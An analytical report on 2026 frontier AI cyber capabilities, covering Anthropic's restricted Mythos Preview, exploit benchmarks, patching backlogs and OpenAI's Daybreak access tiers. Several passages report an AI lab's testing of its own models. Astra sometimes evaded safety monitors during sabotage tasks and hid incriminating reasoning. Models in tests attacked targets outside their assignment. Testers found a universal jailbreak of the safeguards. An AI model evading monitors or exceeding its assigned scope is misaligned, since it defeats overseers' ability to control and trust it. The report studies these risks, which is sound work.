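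Two academic benchmarks that appeared after the launch measure exploit building. ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, asks a model to build exploits for 41 old flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model also gets the patches that fixed the flaws, and scoring is automatic. An exploit at the highest level lets the attacker run any code. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview reached this level for 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model reached it with the same tools. One other model reached it for two flaws with proprietary tools. On the benchmark's overall scale, Mosk gives scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8.

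ExploitBench gives the model both the flaw and its patch, so it tests how well the model can work backwards from a fix to an attack. The results suggest that, for well-protected software, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 at this step is wider than the AI panel in *The Oracle's Gambit* estimated, although ExploitBench does not measure weekly chances. It also does not test whether a model can find a flaw.

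ExploitGym covers more software, with 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source projects. The model gets a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to build an exploit. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. Mythos Preview failed to do so in more than 80% of cases. The standard setup also switches off some protections that real systems use.

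Anthropic supported the development of both benchmarks and itself ran the trials of Mythos Preview, so neither benchmark is wholly independent of the company. The ExploitBench researchers did check the results and transcripts.

Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 appears to vary with the skill being tested. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% in Anthropic's own trials, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded ten times as often as Opus 4.6.

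This may be why commentators read AISI's first results in opposite ways. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* found Mythos Preview only comparable to rival models on isolated tasks but more interesting in long attacks. Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, called it powerful on isolated tasks but weaker on complex attack chains. UC Today was comparing the model with its rivals, while Quinn seems to have been judging it by whether it could complete the whole attack, which it failed to do seven times out of ten. The gap between Mythos Preview and its rivals on isolated tasks was also wider for the hardest ones. On AISI's expert-level tasks, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

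### How long the head start lasted

The head start that Mythos Preview gave defenders has several possible end points, and the organisations that joined in June had much less time than the first group.

| What ends the head start | Date | Head start from April 7 | Head start from June 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 16 days | None |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 with safeguards | June 9, 2026 | 63 days | 7 days |
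| Many other companies have Mythos-class models (Anthropic's forecast) | December 2026 to June 2027 | 8 to 14 months | 6 to 12 months |

Partners who started in March had up to 37 days more than the third column shows.

GPT-5.5 was the first model to nearly match Mythos Preview. It was the second model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in two of ten attempts in AISI's first report and three of ten in a later one. It scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level tasks, at 71.4%, but clearly lower on ExploitBench. After 16 days, an attacker already inside a poorly defended network could therefore have had comparable help from GPT-5.5, but an attacker who needed a new browser exploit could not.

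That attacker would also have had to get past OpenAI's safeguards. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that bypassed the safeguards for every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying that the final version worked. A skilled attacker might therefore have gained the capability soon after April 23, though AISI's experts know far more about evading safeguards than most criminals do.

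The release of Fable 5 on June 9 makes it similarly hard to say when the partners' head start ended. If attackers could get round the model's safeguards, the head start ended then, after 63 days. If not, attackers gained little and it continued. Defenders outside the programme also gained little from the release, because Fable 5 blocked their dual-use work too.

Both head starts are short compared with the time defenders need. Verizon's median time to patch a flaw is 43 days, so 16 days would have been too short for a typical organisation even if every patch had existed on April 7. With 63 days, software makers would have had about 20 days to find the flaws and write, test and ship the patches, if organisations then took 43 days to install them. Both head starts are also shorter than the best ones in *The Oracle's Gambit*.

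The defenders' head start would most clearly end when an equally capable model without safeguards, such as an open-weight one, became available. On June 2 Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and warned that those companies could release them without adequate safeguards.

### Reports of unauthorised access

Some people outside the selected group of defenders may also have had early access to Mythos Preview. On April 21 Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. They had used it regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems, but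 did not confirm the access itself. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic had found no breach of its own systems.

If Bloomberg is right, defenders had no head start over this group. The group's stated lack of interest in hacking protected them more than the access controls did. Fortune (2026) adds that the group still had access when Bloomberg reported on it, and that the security chief David Lindner was not surprised by how quickly the model leaked. The reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

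More partners with early access can fix more software, but the episode also shows that access can leak through each added partner or its suppliers. The organisations that joined in June had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got the model.

### Anthropic's case for restriction

Anthropic restricted the model to gain time, because it expected that other developers would soon have the same capability, including some that might not use it safely. In its April announcement, the company wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reported that Anthropic had also privately warned top government officials about large-scale cyberattacks.

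In *Project Glasswing: An initial update*, published on May 22, 2026, Anthropic said it expects models like Mythos Preview to make software much safer in the long run, because developers will catch flaws before shipping. In the meantime, people can find flaws faster than they can fix them, and releasing the model to everybody would make attacks easier while many flaws remained unfixed. Anthropic gave the model first to organisations whose code many others rely on, since one fix there can protect a very large number of users.

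The other part of the argument concerns safeguards. Anthropic wrote in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. On June 2 it said again that it had yet to develop them, and on June 9 it released Fable 5. Anthropic had explained that safeguards need to be both strong and precise, because an attacker and a defender can make the same request. Fable 5's safeguards seem to have given up precision for strength by blocking dual-use cyber work altogether. Under the October tiers, Anthropic instead tries to tell attackers from defenders by checking who they are.

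### Objections to the restriction

Public models can also find many flaws, which is one objection to withholding Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote in May that many generally available models could already find large numbers of them, and that customers had used one, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 in three weeks. But Anthropic says these models miss the most sophisticated flaws and are worse at exploiting what they find. ExploitBench supports the claim about exploitation. Every model in the test could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could reliably break out of the sandbox, a barrier that stops a flaw in V8 from exposing the rest of the browser. The restriction therefore probably did less to stop attackers from finding flaws than to stop them from building exploits for well-protected software.

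A second objection is that Anthropic exaggerated the danger for commercial reasons. The company sells access to the model, and a reputation for exceptional power may help sales. Quinn calls the model "much-hyped" and stresses that AISI could not establish whether it threatens well-defended systems. There is also some evidence that the model overrates the severity of the flaws it finds. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 open-source flaws that it had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. Still, AISI's results make it hard to dismiss the jump in capability as marketing. It remains unproven how much damage attackers could have done with the model against organisations that watch their networks and respond to intrusions.

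The restriction also favoured large American firms. Mosk notes that all the launch partners are headquartered in the United States and are among the largest makers of software that other firms depend on. Anthropic's existing rules excluded companies controlled from China or Russia, and independent researchers who look for flaws in other companies' products could use only public models. Mosk argues that this makes software security unequal between countries. HaystackID similarly says that defenders outside the programme face the new threat "without the tool".

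Anthropic's answer is that outsiders benefit when the makers of widely used software fix it, and that it always meant to widen access. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. But those fixes do not help organisations that depend on other products or wrote their own software. Independent researchers also had to wait until October 6, six months after the launch, to apply for Mythos-class models through the verification programme. By the time of Mythos 5.2, the price had fallen to $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million produced, about a third of the Mythos Preview price, so smaller defenders who pass the checks can afford to use it more.

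## What the selected firms did with their head start

Early access protects people only if it leads to fixes that users install. Two sources have 2026 data on this. Anthropic tracked what happened to the flaws its models found in open-source software, and Mosk used public records to study 13 large organisations that had Mythos Preview. Their results seem to conflict. Open-source maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, struggled to keep up, while the large organisations disclosed more than twice as many flaws without taking longer to fix them.

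### From suspected flaw to patch

By May 22, 2026, about six weeks after announcing the model, Anthropic had used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model had reported 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Maintainers had patched 75 flaws of that severity.

| Stage | High or critical, May 22 | All severities, May 22 | All severities, November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
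| Suspected | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by reviewers | 1,752 | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |

The first column comes from Anthropic's May update. The second comes from Anthropic's public dashboard, as recorded in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). The third comes from the same dashboard in November (Anthropic, 2026) and includes flaws found by other Claude models.

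Nobody had yet checked most of the 6,202 flaws. Six outside security firms do most of the checking. For each flaw, a reviewer reproduces the problem and reassesses its severity, then someone looks for an existing fix and writes a detailed report. Few flaws were ruled out because the model was wrong.

Anthropic had reported only 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, and another 827 confirmed ones were waiting to be reported. Several maintainers had told the company that they were severely short of capacity and had already received a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other people. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Others asked for unchecked findings, so the 530 include about 175 that no reviewer had confirmed.

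Anthropic gave three reasons why maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 flaws. Most of the flaws were still within the 90 days that coordinated disclosure allows. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic's count probably missed some patches. Its reports were also adding to an already overloaded system. Patching a high or critical flaw took two weeks on average, but that average presumably leaves out the flaws that nobody had patched yet.

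In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. Anthropic has since published details of flaws whose disclosure period has ended.

The November figures also help to test Anthropic's first reason. If maintainers had mainly needed more time, the share of reported flaws with a patch should have risen sharply by the autumn, but it rose only from 6% to 12%. Between the two dates, the number of reported flaws grew by about 149 a week and the number of patches by about 23. The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws grew from about 1,500 to almost 4,500, which would take nearly four years to clear at about 23 patches a week. Some of these reports are recent and others do not need a patch,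 so the true backlog is smaller. Still, November 2 was 209 days after the launch, longer than the 168-day head start that worked best in *The Oracle's Gambit*.

Checking the findings also remained a limit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". By then it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. It also launched OSS Scanner, which lets a project request a scan and sort the results itself. Maintainers get the reports sooner this way but have to do the checking that Anthropic's reviewers would otherwise have done.

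### A dispute over the count

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reads the same data more harshly and counts only 217 fixes, compared with 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. The lower number comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list that identifies each flaw only by a hash until its disclosure period ends. The ledger probably shows fewer fixes because many of those periods are still running. VulnCheck also found 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, and software makers usually publish a CVE together with a fix, so 217 is almost certainly too low.

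VulnCheck warned in September that other people would find and fix flaws while Anthropic was still holding them. It noted then that projects had already patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck now also sees confirmation in the roughly 1,650 findings that the ledger marks as duplicates, but this evidence is weaker. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses that label for a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the duplicates show that Anthropic counted some bugs more than once, not that outsiders found them first. They probably also explain why the number of unverified reports fell from nearly 5,000 in October to 3,225 in November.

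Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs, and VulnCheck concludes that Anthropic overstated the danger. The low rate is weak evidence for that, because attackers never exploit most CVEs, and the rate would probably also be low if defenders had found the flaws first.

### Firefox and curl

Mozilla got much further and is the clearest case of access to Mythos Preview leading to patches. While testing the model, it found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl*, in the Swedish trade paper Elektroniktidningen, reports that 180 of the 271 were of high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Across all versions of Firefox, Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in April, compared with a record of 31 the year before.

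The same article describes a very different result for curl, a data-transfer program with some 20 billion installations. In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl's code. The model's report listed five "confirmed" flaws, but curl's team accepted only one, of low severity. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing. Other AI tools had already helped his team fix 200 to 300 bugs, so there may have been little left to find. Firefox is also a much larger program, so it may have had more flaws to begin with.

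Anthropic later found a high-severity flaw in curl, which persuaded Stenberg to try OSS Scanner. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the result was a single automated email on November 5 reporting 45 vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own analysis rated one medium and 44 low, and many came with a suggested patch. Nine days later, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, the team had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered almost all the rest ordinary bugs.

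That is 11%, while Anthropic's reviewers confirm 94% of the findings they check. One project cannot establish a general rate, and curl is unusually well tested. The two percentages also measure different things. The reviewers did not check the curl reports, and their 94% includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers do not intend to fix. A real finding may therefore not be a security problem that needs patching, but a maintainer still has to spend time establishing this. Stenberg writes that his team now struggles to find time to develop curl while handling the vulnerability reports.

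### What changed at the large firms

Mosk's study covers 177,104 flaws disclosed between January 2024 and October 2026. The 13 organisations with access are the 11 outside launch partners, Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. Anthropic's terms bar all of these firms from using its models. A second group is 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle and Intel. Comparisons with this group end in May 2026 because some of its firms may have gained access in June.

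Mosk estimates the effect of access using difference-in-differences, which subtracts an outcome's change in the group without access from its change in the group with access. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

Disclosures by the firms with access rose by about 120% relative to those by the Chinese firms in the six months after the launch, or about 36 more flaws per firm each month on top of an earlier average of 29. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 13 firms, and a method suited to small groups gives a range of about 40% to 240%. The change also varied widely between firms. Google went from 70 flaws a month before the launch to 267 in April and May, while Apple went from 56 to 59.

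The number of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%, or 23 more per firm each month, so the additional flaws were not mostly trivial. A flaw counts as high-impact if it could do more damage than the median flaw, which includes about half of the flaws these firms disclosed before the launch. Flaws that an attacker could exploit over the internet without an account or the victim's help roughly doubled. The increase also included flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks.

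Mosk finds little sign that the firms were publishing an old backlog. A software maker reserves a CVE number when it accepts a report or confirms a flaw, and publishes the entry later. Almost all the additional disclosures were of flaws whose numbers the firms had reserved within the previous three months. The typical delay between reserving a number and publishing the entry fell from 75 days to 22.

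Mosk measured the speed of repair using flaws that the Zero Day Initiative had reported to software makers. The firms with access did not become slower at fixing these flaws relative to other firms, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, still shipped fixes for flaws in these firms' software a median of one day after publication.

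### How much of the increase came from early access

Firms as large as Anthropic's partners might have disclosed more flaws in 2026 anyway. Mosk tests this possibility in several ways. The two groups did not diverge significantly in the months before early access began. Mosk finds no effect when the launch is dated a year earlier, and still finds an increase of about 99% after allowing the selected firms their own upward trend. Leaving out any one firm changes the result little. None of these tests can rule out another change at large American firms at about the same time as the launch, such as wider use of other AI tools.

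Claude Opus 4.6 may account for part of this effect. It came out in February, and Chinese firms could not use it either. When Mosk accounts for it separately, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview falls to about 63%. That estimate may be too low, because launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March and this test attributes the March rise to Opus 4.6.

Who reported the flaws also casts doubt on how much of the increase came from early access. Credited finds by the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32, which is the most direct evidence that access mattered. But that rise accounts for only about a third of the total increase. Individual researchers with no listed employer, who generally had no access to the model, also found about 75% more flaws in these firms' products relative to Chinese products. Early access does not explain that part of the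 increase, but better public models may.

Relative to the 26 large non-Chinese firms, the selected firms' disclosures rose by only about 40%, and the result is weakly significant. Much of the discrepancy with the comparison with Chinese firms may come from timing, since the non-Chinese comparison covers only the first two months after the launch. In those months the gap with the Chinese firms was also modest, at about 27% and then 68%, and it grew later.

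China's disclosure rules could also bias the estimate. Since 2021, software makers there have had to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and nobody may share the details with foreign organisations other than the maker. Constant rules would not cause a bias, but stricter enforcement after April would make the selected firms' increase look larger than it was. Mosk found no sign of this. After the launch, the number of flaws that Chinese makers published themselves rose from 46 a month to 62, and outside researchers did not shift towards publishing without the makers' cooperation. However, any flaws that the authorities kept out of every database would not appear in the public data.

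Early access also seems to have changed where outside researchers work. Mosk followed 7,237 of them who were credited with finding a flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the selected firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than would otherwise have been expected, and about two and a half times as many as expected in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They were just as likely to remain active. Firms without access may therefore have gotten some help from researchers who no longer wanted to compete with Mythos Preview.

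The shift is small in absolute terms. For researchers who had done most of their work on the selected firms' code, it is about one fewer flaw there every two years. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch. Total outside reports to the selected firms still roughly tripled, mainly because of researchers who had received no credit in 2024.

### A smaller share exploited, but not a smaller number

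More disclosures are useful only if they prevent attacks. They could also cause attacks, because attackers can learn about flaws from them. Mosk measured the share and the number of flaws that attackers exploited.

| Outcome for firms with access | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points from 1.6% (not significant) |
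| Share exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points from 1.7% (not significant) | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Share already exploited when disclosed (zero-days) | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |
| Number exploited within three months | No estimate | No significant change |

The most consistent result is the fall in the zero-day share, by about 70% in one comparison and 60% in the other. This fall alone doesn't show that the firms prevented attacks, because disclosing more flaws also lowers the share. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.7%, within three months. If the firms disclose 830 flaws a month and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 0.8%.

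Mosk accepts this explanation. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the lower share reflects dilution. The number of zero-days also did not fall, as it should have if the firms were finding flaws before attackers could use them. Mosk writes in the summary that the model helped defenders fix flaws "before attackers exploited them". This is true of the additional flaws in that attackers were not using them, but the study does not show that attackers would have used them later.

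It may also be too early to tell. Before the launch, attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September, and these firms have only about four a month. The data could rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. The comparison with Chinese firms is especially weak because researchers take much longer to detect attacks on Chinese products. Only eight flaws in Chinese products counted as exploited within three months in this period, against 59 at the firms with access. Because there are so few firms and attacks, Mosk calls the fall in the exploited share suggestive rather than established.

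Somewhat reassuringly, the additional disclosures did not lead to more attacks. The new flaws scored about as high as earlier ones on a standard system for predicting exploitation. In the comparison with the large non-Chinese firms, public exploit code for the selected firms' flaws also grew roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers therefore had more material to work with but do not seem to have used it. Mosk suggests that they have limited capacity and choose the flaws that promise the highest return. If so, attacks may increase once AI lets them exploit more flaws with the same effort.

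### Why the firms kept pace and the volunteers did not

The two sources conflict less than they seem to, because they count different things. Mosk counts a flaw only after it is disclosed, usually with a fix, so the data leave out flaws still waiting in a firm's queue. By May 22, Anthropic's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month across 13 firms. The groups differ, but the gap is so large that the 13 firms, too, were probably finding far more flaws than they could fix. Mosk concludes that repair may become the main constraint.

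Keeping pace is also a modest standard. The study shows that these firms did not become slower after they got access, but before then they had fixed only 28% of the Zero Day Initiative's reports in the sample within 90 days.

But part of the difference is real. A large firm pays people to fix its own code and can find and patch a flaw without involving anyone else. A flaw in open-source code has to go from Anthropic to a reviewer and then to a maintainer, who is often a volunteer. Anthropic gives a similar explanation for why its business customers patch flaws faster. In Mosk's figures, disclosures by the Linux Foundation, the launch partner that supports open-source projects, rose from about 9 a month to 13 in April and May and then fell back to about 10, while Microsoft's rose from 100 to 592. One organisation with so few flaws is weak evidence, but it is consistent with what the maintainers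 say.

The Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants in March to help maintainers sort the incoming reports and fix the flaws they describe, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others paid for the grants. In August Anthropic added a fund of $35 million in credits for open-source security. TNW (2026) reports that the fund will support patching flaws in widely used projects, automating that work so that other projects can copy it, and developing designs that rule out whole classes of attack. The credits pay for the use of a model but not for a maintainer's time, so they will help most where the model can take over checking and patching without a person having to decide whether each patch is right.

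Neither source can show whether users installed the fixes. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the software's maintainers have released a fix, and Mosk's data cover only software makers and Linux distributions.

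## OpenAI's Daybreak: a limited public model and a freer version for verified defenders

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI released its strongest models to the public, with safeguards that block much security work. It then relaxed the safeguards for people who verified their identity. The safeguards are meant to delay when attackers get the models' security capabilities, and the identity checks let defenders get them sooner.

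The programme began on February 5, 2026, as Trusted Access for Cyber, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. An attacker and a defender can make the same request, so OpenAI decided to consider who was asking as well as what they asked for (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI, 2026). It also expected other capable models, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon, and wanted defenders to start before then. In May it introduced Daybreak, a broader initiative that now includes this kind of access (The Hacker News, 2026).

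### What Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red unlock

To guard against misuse, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading public model in July 2026, to refuse some requests, and separate filters screen what users ask. On August 10 OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers that roughly match these two layers of protection.

Daybreak Blue removes the filters but keeps the model's own refusals. OpenAI recommends it to most defenders, for work such as finding flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches. Daybreak Red offers separate models, which OpenAI has trained to refuse less and to perform better at some offensive tasks. It is for people whose authorised work includes building exploits or breaking into systems to test them.

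OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of these requests from the public and 2.0% from users with Blue access. In Daybreak Red, GPT-5.5-Cyber complied with 57.3% and the newer GPT-5.6-Cyber with 95.0%. Blue access therefore made almost no difference to compliance with these requests. The results provide little evidence about ordinary defensive work, and the test measured whether a model complied, not whether its answer worked.

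Refusals also seem to depend on the setting. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access built exploits on ExploitBench and outperformed GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limit of 300 turns. OpenAI says Sol still refuses some tasks, such as break-in tests on live systems, so it may refuse less often when the target is an isolated test program.

GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. But it scored lower on a test of finding and reporting flaws, and OpenAI attributes the lower score to its shorter reports. The Next Web concludes that the specialist model is better at the narrow offensive task but not at all the related work. A team that mainly needs clear reports may lose little by staying with Blue.

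### Identity checks, monitoring and partners

Individuals and organisations can apply to Daybreak. OpenAI verifies their identity, has them make legal declarations about their work, restricts what they may do and monitors their use. From September 1 it required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password useless on its own. Requests made through the programming interface of GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November, must by default come from approved networks, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

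Many organisations benefit without having an account, because security firms such as Accenture and CrowdStrike can use either tier on their customers' behalf. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that customers never get direct access to the model, and that each firm agrees with its customer what the firm may test. This leaves OpenAI with fewer accounts to monitor, but it has to rely on the firms' judgement and security.

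OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names the first organisations to sign up, including five of Anthropic's eleven launch partners for Project Glasswing: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Some of the rise in disclosures that Mosk's study of the launch partners attributes to Mythos Preview may therefore have come from OpenAI's models. Oracle, a member of one of Mosk's comparison groups, also signed up, which would make the effect of Mythos Preview look smaller in that comparison.

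### How long defenders waited for each freer version

Defenders usually had to wait for a freer version after the general release.

| General model | General release (2026) | Freer version | Freer version released (2026) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5 | Same model through Trusted Access for Cyber | February 5 | None |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5 | GPT-5.4-Cyber | By April 15 | At most 41 days |
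| GPT-5.5 | April 23 | GPT-5.5-Cyber, limited preview | About May 7 | About 14 days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23 | GPT-5.5-Cyber, full version | June 22 | 60 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9 | GPT-5.6-Cyber | August 10 | 32 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | GPT-6 Cyber | November 5 | 63 days |

The general-release dates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 are the dates of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The date for GPT-5.4-Cyber is less certain because it comes from a blog post, gu-log's *GPT-5.4-Cyber* (2026). According to that post, the model could analyse compiled programs without their source code and was available only to users at the highest level of verification.

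OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) explains that the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly reduced unnecessary refusals, while the full version was also more capable.

The table counts each delay only until the first customers got the model, and others waited longer. OpenAI did not open GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Daybreak Red customers until November 5, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. That was 119 days after the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers first and planned to extend it to the rest over the following weeks.

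Mythos Preview's chosen defenders had that model 63 days before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Astra's release went in the opposite order. The public got a restricted model 63 days before the first Red customers got the specialist version, so the delay gave those customers no head start. An attacker who found a way around Astra's safeguards in September could have been ahead of most verified defenders for several weeks. Whether attackers get ahead therefore depends heavily on how well the safeguards work and on what defenders can use while they wait.

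### How OpenAI handled Astra

OpenAI's internal safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, set two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find flaws and build working zero-day exploits for many well-protected systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

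On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights and monitored everything it did as an agent. If somebody had stolen the weights at this stage, attackers would have had the model without safeguards before any outside defender could use it.

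OpenAI also paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer and restarted the main one on August 28.

On September 1 OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but its training data might have included some of the old flaws or their exploits, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and found and used two zero-days while taking it. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and, in a separate test, gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

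The rollout began two days later, 27 days after the first warning. A limited group of organisations in Daybreak got Astra first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

OpenAI relied on stronger safeguards to make this release acceptable. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The 8.5% that Astra did not refuse matters because an attacker can keep trying, but filters and account monitoring add protection. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky.

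Monitoring a model's written reasoning has become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when instructed to carry out certain sabotage tasks. This weakness matters most if the model itself acts against instructions, since a malicious user's requests are visible anyway.

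### What defenders could use before GPT-6 Cyber

Between September 3 and November 5, a small group of testers could use Astra, the general model, with fewer restrictions for advanced security work. They did not have an early copy of GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI planned to extend this access to Daybreak Blue afterwards, but did not announce a date in advance.

OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Red* still listed an older model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, as the Red tier's default on September 5, two days after Astra's rollout began. A defender could therefore choose between Astra, which was more capable, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refused fewer requests.

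Even with Blue access, Astra refused every task on RemoteExploitBench, a test of attacks on remote systems, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, so the test probably has about 20. For this kind of work, the 63-day delay affected anyone who had only Blue access.

### What GPT-6 Cyber found

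GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra with further training for security work. Before its release, OpenAI's researchers ran it on widely used software. Outsiders have checked some of the results more thoroughly than others.

| Result | Figure | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for the Linux kernel | 948, of which 588 use previously unknown flaws | OpenAI's count; maintainers have received 304 critical findings |
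| Previously unknown, high-severity Firefox flaws | 81 | Mozilla rated the severity and has released many fixes |
| ExploitGym | 48.5%, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber | None; OpenAI ran its own version of the test |
| Tests in which the model attacked something outside its assignment | 0.07%, against 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber | None |
| Unknown flaws in power-grid engineering software | 2 | Dragos, an industrial security firm working with OpenAI, ran the test |

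GPT-6 Cyber's largest result was on Linux, where it reproduced 1,724 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and built exploits for 55% of them, or about 950. GPT-5.6 Sol built 166 with the same testing system. The TechCrunch reporter Fernholz writes in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that the work cost $1.2 million. That comes to about $1,270 per exploit. Many criminal groups and any state could afford to look for a few such flaws if they had a comparable model.

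The result also weakens one of OpenAI's arguments for broad access. In GPT-5.6's system card, OpenAI reasoned that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and that this gave defenders an opportunity that might narrow as models improved. Four months later, GPT-6 Cyber could exploit more than half the kernel flaws it reproduced. Building an exploit in a laboratory is easier than attacking an organisation that is watching its network, but the gap between models' ability to find flaws and their ability to exploit them seems to have narrowed.

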